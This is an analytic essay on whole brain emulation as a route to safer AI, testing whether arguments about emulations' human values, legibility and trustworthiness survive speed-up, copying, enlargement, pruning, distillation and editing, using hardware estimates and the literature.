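# Enhancing brain emulations: which safety premises fail, and at which stage

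## What brain emulation is, and the four premises of the case for reaching it first

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a human mind into software. An emulation is a program that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and behave as that person would. Nobody has built one for a human or any other animal.

Since about 2009, some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have argued that humanity would be safer if emulation arrived before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people in most or all kinds of thinking. This emulation-first case depends on claims about what an emulation would be like, such as that it would have human values and that people could understand it. These claims describe a baseline emulation, a single instance running at about human speed with nothing deliberately changed. But proponents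 expect much of the benefit to come from emulations that have been sped up, copied, enlarged or edited, and it is far from obvious that the same claims hold for those.

### Three routes to a human-level mind in software

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described how an emulation could be made in a 2014 article for The Conversation. Technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and scan the slices with an array of microscopes, destroying the brain in the process. Image-recognition software would trace the connections between neurons to build a three-dimensional map. Programmers would combine the map with models of how each type of neuron behaves, then run the result on a very large computer. Bostrom thought that this would take sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough, since a team can copy a structure without knowing why it works.

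Brain emulation is usually contrasted with de novo AGI, which people design or train from scratch. Neuromorphic AI falls between the two, borrowing mechanisms from the brain without copying any particular person's brain. Bostrom pictures neuromorphic AI coming from programmers who have learned some of the brain's basic principles, such as its hierarchical handling of perception, and "clobber together" a working system from them without getting the biology right.

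For safety, the three differ most in what anyone could know about their motives before switching them on. An emulation gets its motives from the person whose brain was scanned, and that person's life history and acquaintances can provide evidence about them. The motives of a de novo system depend on its design and training. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) describes two hard problems for its designers: how to give a system any chosen set of values, and how to specify human values, such as fairness, in terms the system can use. A neuromorphic system may be the worst of the three. On Eth's account of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), it would be messier than a clean design, and so harder to align with any given values, and it would lack the compassion that comes with a copied human brain.

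Eth turns this ranking into a J-shaped curve, with similarity to the human brain on the horizontal axis and expected safety on the vertical. Safety falls at first, as designs get messier, then rises steeply near an exact copy, where human values are copied along with everything else. The curve represents a judgement and has no data behind it. It implies that editing an emulation to improve it would lower its expected safety, because the edited mind would be less like a human brain and closer to the neuromorphic designs at the curve's lowest point.

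The boundaries between the categories are unclear in other places too. Eth puts a simulation of a generic human brain somewhere between neuromorphic AI and emulation. The forum discussion *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* includes the claim that emulations stop being emulations and become neuromorphic entities once people have changed them enough. In The Conversation, Bostrom expected a cruder process to come before a faithful one and produce a distorted, "human-ish" mind.

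### A short history of the argument

The technical literature came first. In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford held a two-day meeting of specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing. The announcement, Oxford Martin School's *Workshop* (2007), describes emulation as a formidable engineering problem that extrapolations of current technology might solve. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* the next year.

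The safety argument developed around the Singularity Institute, a Californian research group later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and its annual Singularity Summit. In a talk abstract, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon reports that the "vast majority" of participants in an informal poll at a workshop during the 2009 summit believed emulation would allow a safer entrance to AGI. The abstract doesn't give the number of participants or the wording of the question, so the poll is evidence of little beyond what one small circle believed.

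Anna Salamon gave the talk, joint work with her colleague Carl Shulman, in 2011. MIRI (2014) lists it among the talks at AGI-11, a research conference, and AGI-11's *Schedule* (2011) dates it to 4 August. In the transcript, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon judged that emulation "probably" improves the odds and that speeding up the research was at least worth investigating. She was least sure whether anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation needs computing hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and progress in any of these also helps people who are building brain-like AI.

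That doubt prevailed at a two-day workshop held soon after the 2011 summit. Participants put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14% if de novo AI came first, but their collective best guess was still that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology. The deciding reason was that pushing on emulation would, if anything, bring machine superintelligence sooner, which the group thought would make a good outcome less likely. The workshop's report acknowledges many shortcomings in how the organisers elicited these opinions.

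The 2009 poll and the 2011 verdict can both be right, because the poll concerns which order of arrival would be safer and the verdict concerns whether funding research now would bring about that order. Much of the later criticism is about the second question. In The Conversation, Bostrom expected emulation research to lead to neuromorphic AI before it produced even a distorted human mind. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that a true human emulation would help humanity greatly, but argues that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problems involved would be quite bad, because AI developers could use the partial results. Eth replies that funding should be selective. He favours nanoscale neural probes, tiny sensors that record inside living brain tissue, because he thinks emulation probably requires them and they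 would therefore help emulation more than neuromorphic AI.

Eth also reports that Bostrom, after some apparent ambivalence in *Superintelligence*, implies that he would prefer de novo AGI to come first, because a society of emulations would still have to face designed AI later.

### The argument in numbered form

Leaving aside whether anyone can bring emulation about first, the case that it would be safer to do so comes to this:

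1. **Human values.** An emulation has human values, because it copies a brain that has them.
2. **Legible, human-speed cognition.** People can understand how an emulation thinks and can keep pace with it.
3. **Trusted individuals.** An emulation can be a person whom others already know to be trustworthy.
4. **Smaller capability lead.** An emulation, or the group that runs it, would be less far ahead of unaided people and of rival groups than a de novo AGI would be.
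5. **Conclusion.** Therefore, reaching emulation before de novo AGI lowers the risk of catastrophe.

This four-premise argument is a reconstruction. No single proponent sets it out this way, and some premises are better supported than others. Each premise gives a reason to think it would be safer for emulation to arrive first, but the premises do not entail that conclusion, because the reasons must outweigh any new dangers that emulations bring.

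The premise that emulations would have human values has the broadest support. Salamon told her audience that emulations "have our values" and would care whether people continue to exist, but she then added "maybe" and illustrated the downside with a slide of marching soldiers. Eth makes a similar qualification, that the copy has human values to the extent that the original person did. Both support the premise by contrasting emulations with de novo AGI. Salamon argues that values already vary starkly across the animal kingdom and that the space of possible values seems much larger still, so a designer would find it hard to hit the small region compatible with human life.

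The half of the legibility premise about understanding emulations also comes from both Salamon and Eth. Salamon calls emulations a "relatively known quantity", which would let people build some of the safety arrangements before the technology exists. Her abstract says that existing psychology could guide the choice of candidates, and that institutions could give emulations incentives that work because they already work on people. Eth adds that psychology and psychiatry could help diagnose antisocial tendencies in an emulation, whereas no comparable discipline exists for screening a de novo AGI. The other half of the premise is that overseers can keep pace with emulations. Neither Salamon nor Eth expects emulations to stay at human speed, and Salamon talks of running them a hundred or a thousand times faster. Human speed is a property of the baseline emulation, and the premise includes it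 because understanding a mind is of little use to an overseer who cannot react in time.

Eth makes the fullest argument for relying on trusted individuals. He proposes uploading people who are unusually intelligent and ethical. He thinks there is reason to expect something like this, because more people would want to upload someone much more ethical than themselves than someone much less ethical, and public debate over the first candidates would probably be intense. He also raises the main objection. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson's forecast of a society that runs on emulated labour, market forces select emulations for profitability, and Eth accepts that this pressure would probably outweigh the preference for ethical people. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, makes the weaker claim that people could take comfort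 if the earliest emulations in wide use had stable minds, humane feelings and some loyalty to humanity or to established institutions. He doesn't assume that they will have these traits, and his title raises the possibility that they will be untrustworthy.

The argument for a smaller capability lead comes mostly from Eth. He reasoned that the world already held seven billion beings of human-level intelligence and none had managed to take it over, so one more should not be able to either. The first de novo AGI, by contrast, might be vastly more capable than the cleverest human. An emulation could try to improve itself, but the brain's tangled structure would make quick improvement hard. Humanity would therefore have time to stop a dangerous emulation, which it might not have with a rogue de novo system. The comparison with seven billion humans is a good argument about one emulation at human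 speed, but it doesn't apply to a million of them. Salamon did not rely on it, and the dangers she named included clans of copies of a single upload, which could take over by economic means or by hacking.

### Emulations as successors and emulations as researchers

People who hope emulation comes first have meant two different things. In the successor version, humanity, or part of it, moves into software and grows more capable there, and the most powerful agents in the world end up being people or their descendants. The Effective Altruism Forum post on net harm describes a scenario close to this, in which an emulation raises its own intelligence by modifying itself and then somehow prevents AGI from killing everyone.

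In the researcher version, emulations design de novo AGI, and do so more safely than biological humans would. Salamon and Eth both argue mainly for this version. Salamon held that emulation is not a stable state, because simulated researchers can also design AGI, and faster, so a world of emulations leads either to AGI or to some lasting halt in research. Eth says the larger risk from emulations lies in their effect on the later arrival of de novo AGI, rather than in their own arrival. His central argument is that if a team of highly competent emulations could not build a safe AGI, biological humans would be even less likely to. That holds if both teams work under the same pressures. Eth worries that they would not, because Hanson's emulation economy is more competitive than the present one, and firms in a tight race may treat safeguards as a luxury.

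Speed and copying do most of the work in the researcher version. Salamon gave the example of an arms race. The United States was, by her figure, four years ahead of the next country to the nuclear bomb. Suppose that a project with a similar lead reaches emulation, and has the hardware to run its emulations a thousand times faster than human speed. Its staff then have

4 years × 1,000 = 4,000 years

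of subjective time, meaning time as the emulations themselves live through it, in which to design careful safety measures. At a hundredfold they have 400. The sum assumes that the rival has no fast emulations of its own before the four years are up.

If a research team thought a thousand times faster but its test computers stayed the same, each experiment would seem to the team to take a thousand times longer. Salamon expected this to favour deep theoretical understanding over brute-force methods, which use a lot of hardware and leave the builders knowing less about what they have built. Many copies running at high speed could also monitor later, less humanlike AI systems more easily than biological people could. In the talk she also imagined overseers who repeatedly test an emulated person and restart them from a saved state, until they can place that person in a narrow and predictable role,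 though she said moral objections might prevent this.

Eth adds two similar arguments. An AI system that learns values from human feedback could get far more of it from emulated people, who Hanson estimates would typically think a thousand times faster than humans. In a scheme where a human brain supplies the wishes and an attached AI carries them out, using a virtual brain would make it easier to connect the two and would make the combined system fast enough to keep up with other AI.

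Some of the claimed advantages of emulation are also reasons to fear AGI. Salamon described four mechanisms by which AGI could change the world faster than anything since the Industrial Revolution. It can copy itself across all the hardware that has accumulated, it can move to faster machines, its copies can coordinate with few problems, and if it is as good at research as its makers, it can work on improving itself. Later in the same talk, she presented copying, speed and easy coordination as advantages of emulation. A year earlier, Shulman (2010) had argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganism* that closely cooperating groups of copies could raise the risk of overriding human values but could also help to solve global coordination problems.

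Salamon's two positions are consistent, because speed and copying multiply whatever an agent was going to do, and whether that is good or terrible depends on the agent's aims. The argument then depends almost entirely on the premises about values and trust, which must hold for emulations that are fast and numerous. The other two premises fare worse, because the researcher version gives up the advantages they describe. Nobody outside can keep pace with a team that lives through 4,000 years while its rivals live through four, and those 4,000 years are themselves an enormous capability lead.

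### False premises and unsupported ones

A premise can fail by becoming false or by losing its support. If an emulation thinks a thousand times faster than its overseers, the premise that they can keep pace with it is false, and no further evidence will change that. A premise loses its support when the evidence for it no longer applies, whether or not the premise is still true.

Suppose an engineer alters how the neurons learn in an emulation of someone with forty years of decent conduct. Those forty years are a record of her brain before the change. She may be as decent as ever, but anyone who wants to rely on that needs new evidence. Similarly, a bridge's inspection certificate is no longer a reason to think the bridge is sound after the owner replaces the main girders with a different design, though the bridge may be sound or even stronger than before.

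A false premise is a reason to stop or to find another safeguard. If a premise has only lost its support, testing the altered emulation could in principle restore that support, perhaps by comparing the emulation with a copy saved before the change. However, the available tests come from psychology and psychiatry, where researchers developed them on ordinary human brains. An alteration that takes the emulation outside that range therefore weakens the existing evidence about the emulation's values and also makes the tests less reliable.

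Loss of support does nearly as much damage to the emulation-first case as the other kind of failure, because the case rests on a comparison with de novo AGI. An emulation's advantage is that long experience of human beings gives people reason to expect its values to be good, though not to be certain of it. Without that reason, an emulation is a powerful mind with uncertain motives, which is the objection to de novo AGI.

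How much of the advantage is lost depends on the size of the change. Eth expects the brain to tolerate minor mistakes because it is resilient to small perturbations. Salamon warned that brains can quickly become inhuman once editing starts. Both are offering hunches about different sizes of change, and neither reports a measurement.

### The state of the technology in 2025 and 2026

The organisers of Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) knew of no comprehensive evaluation of the field since the 2008 roadmap. Maximilian Schons, a physician, then led *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* and summarised its findings in a 2026 essay, *Building Brains on a Computer*. Schons writes that a viable emulation needs at least a wiring diagram, a model of neural activity, some non-neuronal cells, modulatory systems such as hormones, and the changes in wiring that activity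 causes. The last item covers the brain's update rules, which govern how neurons and synapses change over hours and days and so how a person learns. No existing model of any organism has all of these components.

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University built the closest thing yet to a model of a human brain, simulating 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain activity and ran at 1/120th of natural speed. The team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan a million times too coarse to show it, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. Schons attributes the slowness more to communication between the processors than to raw computing power. Even so, the emulations in Salamon's arms-race example run at a thousand times natural speed, 120,000 times faster than the Fudan simulation.

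Data are scarcer than computing power. No experiment has yet recorded the firing of every neuron in an adult animal's brain. The most complete recording covers about half of the roughly 300 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, for a few minutes, with the worm held still. The fruit fly's wiring diagram is complete, and in 2024 a Berkeley group used it to model feeding and grooming with reasonable accuracy, though most of the virtual brain was silenced.

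If researchers first succeed in modeling a small brain, Schons guesses that a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic and says the human emulation could arrive 20 to 50 years later. He also expects the first human models to be generic, because their builders will have to pool data from many brains. Preserving one individual's memories and personality would take a further step. This matters for the safety argument because a generic model cannot be a person whom others already trust, and nobody knows what values an average of many brains would have.

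Most forecasts now put AGI well before these dates. Schons began his research hoping that emulation would help contain the risks of advanced AI, but the pace of AI development has made him less certain that it would. AI could speed up the neuroscience, but someone would still have to chemically preserve, slice and scan a brain, after testing the whole process on mice. Even with AGI's help, this would probably take a year or more. The case for reaching emulation first would no longer apply, because de novo AGI would already exist.

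People who still take the case seriously therefore argue it mainly for a world where an international moratorium, or something like it, has halted AI development. In such a world, emulations would not have to compete with cheaper and more capable designed systems, and there might be time to build them. The halt would have to last until the emulations were built. It would also have to cover neuromorphic AI, or the spillover that Bostrom predicted would defeat its purpose.

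## Four ways to enhance an emulated brain

Anyone who built an emulation during such a halt would own a mind that runs at about human speed and costs a lot to run, so they would have strong reasons to improve it. They could run it faster, run more copies of it, enlarge its brain, or change how its brain works. These changes differ greatly in how much of the evidence about the original person still applies afterward. They are also hard to separate, because some of the cheapest ways to run a brain faster involve changing the brain.

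### Definitions

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom treat a brain as a state that changes step by step according to rules. Let x(t) be everything that matters about the brain at step t, including its connections, the strengths of its synapses (the junctions between neurons) and its electrical activity. Let I be whatever is coming in from the senses. Then

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

where f stands for all the rules by which neurons and synapses change, from the fast rules of firing to the slow update rules of learning. A program that gives the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs is a simulation of it. An emulation must also have the same f, so that it reaches those outputs by the same internal route. Sandberg and Bostrom allow the emulation to differ from the brain in speed.

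| Enhancement | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up | The number of steps per second of clock time | The state x and the rules f |
| Copying | The number of instances, running or in storage | The rules f, and the state x at the moment of copying |
| Enlargement | The number of parts, so that x has more entries | The existing parts, the connections among them, and the local rules, which also govern the new parts |
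| Architectural edit | The connections among the parts, or f itself | Whatever the engineers leave alone |

An architectural edit is a change to a brain's connections or rules that the brain's own rules would not have produced from its experience. New connections alone are not an edit, because a brain rewires itself whenever it learns.

### How much of the evidence still applies

Of the four enhancements, speed-up preserves the most. Friends and colleagues know a person through her x and her f, and both are the same at any speed. Her inputs change, however. At 100 times human speed, someone outside who takes two seconds to answer a question seems to her to take more than three minutes. Engineers could give her a virtual world and colleagues running at her own pace, but nobody has a record of how she behaves in such a life. At 1,000 times human speed, she would live through 83 years in a month,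 and nobody knows what happens to a mind that goes on for much longer than a human lifetime.

Copying covers saving a state, branching several instances from it, resetting an instance to it, and deleting instances. Everything known about the original is true of each copy at first, but the copies diverge as their experiences differ. Copying can also produce new evidence. In his 2010 paper on cooperating copies, Shulman suggests putting copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and observing their software directly as they respond. The findings would apply to every other copy that starts from the same saved state. A copy could also be reset and put through the same staged emergency a hundred times without remembering earlier runs, which no biological person could do.

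Selection among copies weakens the evidence even though it edits nothing. Shulman describes teaching thousands or millions of copies by different methods, using the best performers as the template for the next generation and deleting the rest. Every survivor developed through ordinary learning under an unchanged f. But a person's record is a guide to what she would usually become, and the survivor is one outcome among thousands or millions, picked for its test scores. After twenty generations, she could have changed so much that her friends would not recognise her.

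Small enlargements have some natural precedent. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the volume of a human brain as roughly 1,000 to 1,400 cubic centimetres, so an emulation with 5% more cortex could still be within the range of ordinary people. But people with large brains grew up with them. Sandberg and Bostrom note that the adult neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, gains few new neurons, so no one knows from experience what happens when an adult suddenly acquires more of it.

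Pure enlargement is also an idealisation, because new neurons are useless until they connect to old ones, and the old ones then receive new signals. A sensible rule is that adding cortex counts as enlargement if engineers wire it the way neighbouring cortex is already wired, and as editing if they invent a new pattern. In both cases, the person's memories and habits are at first still stored in the old parts, so her history remains a fair guide to her early behaviour. Her history becomes a less reliable guide as the new parts learn and take over some of the old parts' functions.

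There is no general answer for architectural edits, because they range from cutting one connection to replacing the rule by which every synapse learns. Shulman expected that most attempts to alter the software by imitating drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes would leave an emulation impaired or mentally ill, and that occasionally one would make it more productive. That is a reasonable guess about random changes to a complicated system. If it is right, successful edits would come only after many failures, and the engineers might know that an edit works without knowing why.

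### How fast an emulation could run

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a writer using the name djbinder, gives a more detailed estimate of speed, far below the 100 to 1,000 times human that Salamon assumed. The author takes credit for the ideas but says that the AI model Claude mostly wrote the appendices, which contain the detailed hardware accounting. The figures are therefore best treated as rough estimates, though the main steps are simple enough to check.

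The calculation starts from a model with 86 billion neurons, each divided into five compartments, and 170 trillion synapses. The program updates all of them every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, which at human speed takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations per second. Synapses account for 98% of that work, and nearly all of it is wasted, because neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second while the program checks their synapses 10,000 times. The program can instead leave each synapse alone until a signal arrives, then calculate exactly how it would have changed since its last update. This method and less precise arithmetic reduce the total to between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, including an allowance for long-term learning.

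Memory then becomes the main constraint. Storing the synapses takes several petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), all of which must stay in fast memory whether or not it is in use. An H100, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of AI computing power, holds 80 gigabytes. djbinder concludes that one emulation at human speed needs the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s (central estimate 20,000), which would rent for $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

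The emulation's speed depends on how quickly this machine can complete each step. It has 100 microseconds per step at human speed, and 100/N at N times human speed. All the chips must finish a step and exchange their results before the next can begin. With 20,000 chips, each chip simulates 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed, the machine has 20 microseconds per step, which leaves about 9 for synapses and messages between chips. At ten times, it has only 10 microseconds, which is too short even to update the neurons. The post therefore puts the practical limit at about five times human speed.

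More chips would increase the emulation's speed, up to a point. By djbinder's figures, updating the neurons at human speed would take about 2,300 chips if memory were no constraint. Scaling that figure to higher speeds, assuming the work divides perfectly among chips, gives the following requirements.

| Speed relative to a human | Time per step | Chips needed to update the neurons in time |
|---|---|---|
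| 1 | 100 microseconds | 2,300 |
| 5 | 20 microseconds | 11,500 |
| 10 | 10 microseconds | 23,000 |
| 100 | 1 microsecond | 230,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 microseconds | 2.3 million |

A machine with 20,000 chips narrowly misses ten times human speed. One with 40,000 chips, at the expensive end of the range, would reach it with about 4 microseconds per step to spare, while one with 10,000 could not reach even five times human speed. The limit of five therefore applies to only one size of machine, and the cheapest machines are the slowest.

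At 100 times human speed, network delay replaces the number of chips as the main difficulty. On the forecast djbinder uses, 230,000 H100s would be under 1% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026. But a message takes about a microsecond to cross a network and return, which is all the time available for the step. The post concludes that no number of chips would overcome this delay.

That conclusion may be too strict. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even the brain's fastest fibres take about a millisecond to carry a signal from one side to the other. A millisecond is ten steps, so a chip simulating one side of the brain does not need data from the far side at every step. If engineers placed neighbouring neurons on the same chip or on adjacent ones, an emulation running at 100 times human speed could allow long-distance messages 10 microseconds to arrive. At 1,000 times, it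 could allow only one microsecond, which is again the limit of the network. On this reasoning, the bottom of Salamon's range is hard but conceivable, and the top is close to impossible with present networks.

Special-purpose hardware could improve on all of these numbers. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the main hardware bottlenecks are memory capacity and the links between processors. AI chips are a poor match because their fastest circuits multiply large, dense grids of numbers, which brain simulation rarely requires. A purpose-built chip could use that space for memory, put the memory beside the circuits that update it, and connect directly to neighbouring chips. How much this would gain is unknown. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) assumes that speed rises in proportion to computing power until it reaches a limit set by how far the brain's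 work can run in parallel, but he doesn't estimate that limit.

### Speed-ups that are really edits

If better hardware doesn't deliver a speed-up of 100 times, engineers can reduce the computation the brain model needs by using simpler neurons, removing synapses, or training a smaller network to imitate the whole model. Each of these methods changes at least one of x and f, so none of them is speed-up as defined above, which leaves both unchanged. From the outside, though, each would look like speed-up, because the same person would appear to be thinking faster on the same machine.

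Simplifying the neurons is the most obvious way to reduce computation. In djbinder's account, a neuron model with several compartments takes roughly 100 times as much computation as a point neuron, which treats the cell as a single unit. Switching to point neurons would remove most of the 11 microseconds. Whether it would also change the person depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, the existence of a level below which the details stop mattering. In a computer, the exact electric currents don't affect the result of a logic operation, so an emulator can copy the logic and ignore the currents. Brains may have such a level too, but nobody has shown where it is. Most participants at the 2007 Oxford workshop placed it somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. Zanichelli and colleagues require a minimal emulation to model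 neurons with compartments, so by their standard, switching to point neurons would turn an emulation into a simulation.

A footnote in the roadmap suggests testing whether a model's error is smaller than the brain's own random noise. If it is, the result is practically indistinguishable from a course the original brain might have taken. Updating a synapse only when a signal arrives takes less computation and easily passes this test, because it gives the same answer. Less precise arithmetic probably passes too, if the program keeps full precision where small errors matter, such as in a neuron about to fire.

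Pruning is much more doubtful. Most synapses are weak and a few are strong, so engineers could delete the weakest 50% to 90% and cut the memory needed by a factor of two to ten. According to the post, nobody has validated this on a biologically detailed brain simulation. Brains prune their own connections, and Zanichelli and colleagues require a minimal emulation to do the same, but a brain prunes over time and by its own rules, while the engineers would delete everything below a threshold at once. Some of those weak synapses might have grown strong over the next month as the person learned. A pruned emulation could therefore pass every test of how the person talks and reasons today, yet learn differently from then on.

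The hardware estimate already accounts for pruning synapses. The central figure of 20,000 chips assumes moderate pruning, and the low figure of 10,000 assumes heavy pruning. Only the high figure of 40,000 is for a brain with all its synapses.

Distillation is the most radical of the four methods. Engineers would record an emulation at work, then train an artificial neural network to reproduce what it does. The network might need much less computation: djbinder cites a 2020 estimate by Carlsmith that 10¹⁵ operations per second could be enough for the brain's cognitive work, several hundred times less than even the streamlined emulation needs. Engineers would have a great deal of training data if they could train a replacement for each brain region on the signals of its neurons, but far less if they could use only what the person says and does. djbinder thinks a network could probably learn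 to predict a person's next few seconds with a reasonable amount of computation, but is much less confident that it could learn to predict how her beliefs and memories would develop over years. To train it to do that, engineers might first have to run the full emulation through those years.

Zanichelli and colleagues give an example of what distillation could lose. Suppose someone trains a language model on a person's diary. The model could imitate her style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent something plausible. An emulation would find the memory, or report that it wasn't there. A network distilled from behaviour has the same limitation as the language model, though it learns from much more data. In the notation above, its outputs match but its f is different throughout, so it is the largest possible kind of architectural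 edit. For safety purposes, it is closer to a de novo system with unusually good training data than to a fast emulation. Evidence about the original person applies to it only as far as someone has checked that the two behave alike.

### Drugs, memory stores and merged minds

A simulated drug can be either an input or an edit, depending on how detailed the emulation is. If the emulation models the receptors on which caffeine acts, engineers can add virtual caffeine to the virtual bloodstream. The drug is then an input, and medical experience with caffeine is relevant. If a cruder emulation lacks this chemistry, engineers would have to imitate the drug by adjusting how neurons fire. That is a temporary edit, and it could go wrong in ways real caffeine doesn't. Software could also apply a "drug" to only one chosen set of synapses, which no pill can do. Even a short dose may do harm, because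 small biochemical changes can alter personality, and the person retains what she learns under the drug's influence after it wears off.

An added memory store could be no enhancement. If an emulated person reads a database on a screen in her virtual office, only her inputs have changed. Adding tissue to her hippocampus, a region that helps to form new memories, would be enlargement. Wiring a database directly into her neurons would be an architectural edit, since no brain has a part like it. Sandberg and Bostrom say that signals fed straight into the brain would have to make sense as neural signals, and they expect virtual brain-computer interfaces to carry no risk of side effects. They are right about infection and scarring, but the brain would still adapt to its new source of signals, and nobody can predict how.

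Merging is harder to classify because the word could describe several operations. Two emulations that exchange messages very quickly are still two people. If engineers join them with a thick bundle of artificial fibres, each brain gains tens of billions of neurons that developed in someone else, along with connections that neither brain grew. This both enlarges and edits each brain. Engineers might also try to combine two copies of one person who had spent a year apart, so that the result remembered both years. The copies start with the same wiring, whereas the neurons of two strangers have no one-to-one match. But neither copy could have reached the combined state by living, so this merger is also an edit. Good evidence about each copy separately would not show how the two sets of changes behave together.

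### No fixed order

The enhancements may not arrive in the order of the table, even though speed-up and copying need only more hardware while enlargement and editing seem to need a better understanding of the brain. Sandberg modelled 100,000 scenarios for when affordable computing power, brain scanning and the necessary neuroscience would arrive. Hardware arrived last in 56% of them, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. With a different set of historical data on computing costs, hardware fell to 32% and neuroscience rose to 51%. Sandberg says that many of the inputs are his own guesses, so the percentages mainly show that the question is open.

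If neuroscience or scanning is the last technology to be ready, there may be a large surplus of hardware when the first emulation succeeds. In the densest part of Sandberg's results, a million dollars would pay for up to about 1,000 emulations. Some scenarios give far higher numbers, which he is reluctant to take seriously. The owners could start with hundreds of copies, or with very fast ones, before anyone had watched an emulation live through an ordinary year.

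If hardware is the last required technology to arrive, a million dollars will buy at most one emulation, and perhaps only a thousandth of one. Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to run slower than a biological brain in that case. The first team to come close to running an emulation would be short of memory, and pruning would be an obvious way to save it. The first version to run could therefore be a pruned one, which would put an edit before speed-up, copying and even the baseline emulation. Its makers would then have no unpruned run of the same brain to compare it with.

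## Does an enhanced emulation keep human values?

If the first emulation to run is a pruned one, its makers will want to know whether it still cares about what the original person cared about. According to the emulation-first case, an emulation has human values because it copies a brain that has them. But "human values" can mean at least three things here, and a brain could keep one while losing another.

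### Three meanings of "human values"

Each meaning depends on a different part of the roadmap's model, in which x is the brain's state and f is the set of rules for how that state changes.

| Meaning | What the emulation shares with a human | Where it resides |
|---|---|---|
| Innate drives | The motives people are born with, such as hunger, fear, loneliness and compassion | Inherited circuits, which are part of x |
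| Present values | What this person cared about on the day of the scan | The learned part of x |
| Human development | The way people come to care about new things as they live and learn | f, above all the slow update rules |

A newborn baby has the innate drives and will develop as humans do, but has no settled values yet. By contrast, Patient H.M., who could not form new memories after brain surgery, still cared about things, but experience could do little to change what he cared about. A cruel person may have human values in all three senses, since the premise is only that an emulation will be human, and humans can be malicious.

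Which meaning matters depends on the emulation's job. An emulation that answers questions for an afternoon only needs decent values now. The members of Salamon's imagined research team live through 4,000 years, and their values would change many times in that span, so the project's safety would depend on how those values change.

In a LessWrong discussion, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, gave a reason to be relaxed about such change. Every generation hands the world to the next without knowing what it will decide. People try to raise decent children and head off problems, and they don't conclude that they have failed just because they can't predict their grandchildren's beliefs. His opponent, who wrote the Effective Altruism Forum post on net harm, answered that people can rely on their successors in this way because those successors are human, and that making a new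 kind of mind with values people like is a different problem.

If that answer is right, it matters more for an emulation to change as a human would than to start with exactly the right opinions. Value drift is a change that the person would not have endorsed beforehand, so not every change of mind counts. Someone who stops caring about her children after a brain injury has undergone value drift, but someone who gives up meat after hearing a good argument usually has not, because her earlier self would accept the change.

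### What a baseline emulation keeps

A perfect baseline emulation has the same x and f as the person, so it keeps her values in every sense. How closely a real emulation could match her depends on the timescale. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, djbinder sorts the brain's processes by how long they take and argues that the slower ones depend on more complicated molecular machinery.

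| Process | Timescale | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Signals passing between neurons | Milliseconds | Decades of experiments support the equations |
| Brief strengthening or weakening of synapses | Hundreds of milliseconds to seconds | Less complete |
| Lasting strengthening or weakening of synapses | Minutes to hours | Models fit laboratory protocols, but may not fit natural activity |
| Growth and loss of synapses | Days to weeks | The least complete |

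Most demonstrations and cost estimates leave out the slow processes and hold long-term synaptic strengths fixed. djbinder expects such a frozen emulation to behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a forum dialogue between Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, davidad and jacobjacob, includes the same worry, that an upload whose synapses don't change might resemble H.M.

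A frozen emulation would have the person's innate drives and present values but no development. Its values could not drift, which seems safer, but it also could not learn anything. One guess, from the net-harm post, is that an emulation good for one minute of human thought would be about as useful as a modern language model. Anyone who wants years of research from an emulation has to give it update rules.

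Those rules are very hard to measure. A scientist would need to watch the same synapses for hours or days in an intact brain, but the microscopes that can resolve synapses destroy the tissue, so each brain yields only one snapshot. Neurons in a dish can be measured repeatedly, but only under unnatural conditions. Another method is to stimulate many dishes of neurons, stop each one at a chosen moment and read out its molecular state. djbinder estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but nobody knows how many measurements would be needed.

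### Filling the gaps with machine learning

Engineers could more easily use machine learning, leaving the unknown parts of the model adjustable and training it until the whole model behaves like a brain. Fruit-fly researchers already do something similar. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) trained their model of part of the fly's brain to perform a task, and Cowley and colleagues (2024) trained theirs to match the fly's behaviour.

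Zanichelli and colleagues would rather infer what each part does from its structure, after first learning how the two are related in small animals. They point to Holler and colleagues (2021), who found that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength. That helps with one electrical property, but it doesn't show how the synapse will change over the next few hours. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect that single-cell recordings of human brain activity will probably never be available, for physical and ethical reasons, so researchers will have to fill some gaps by other means.

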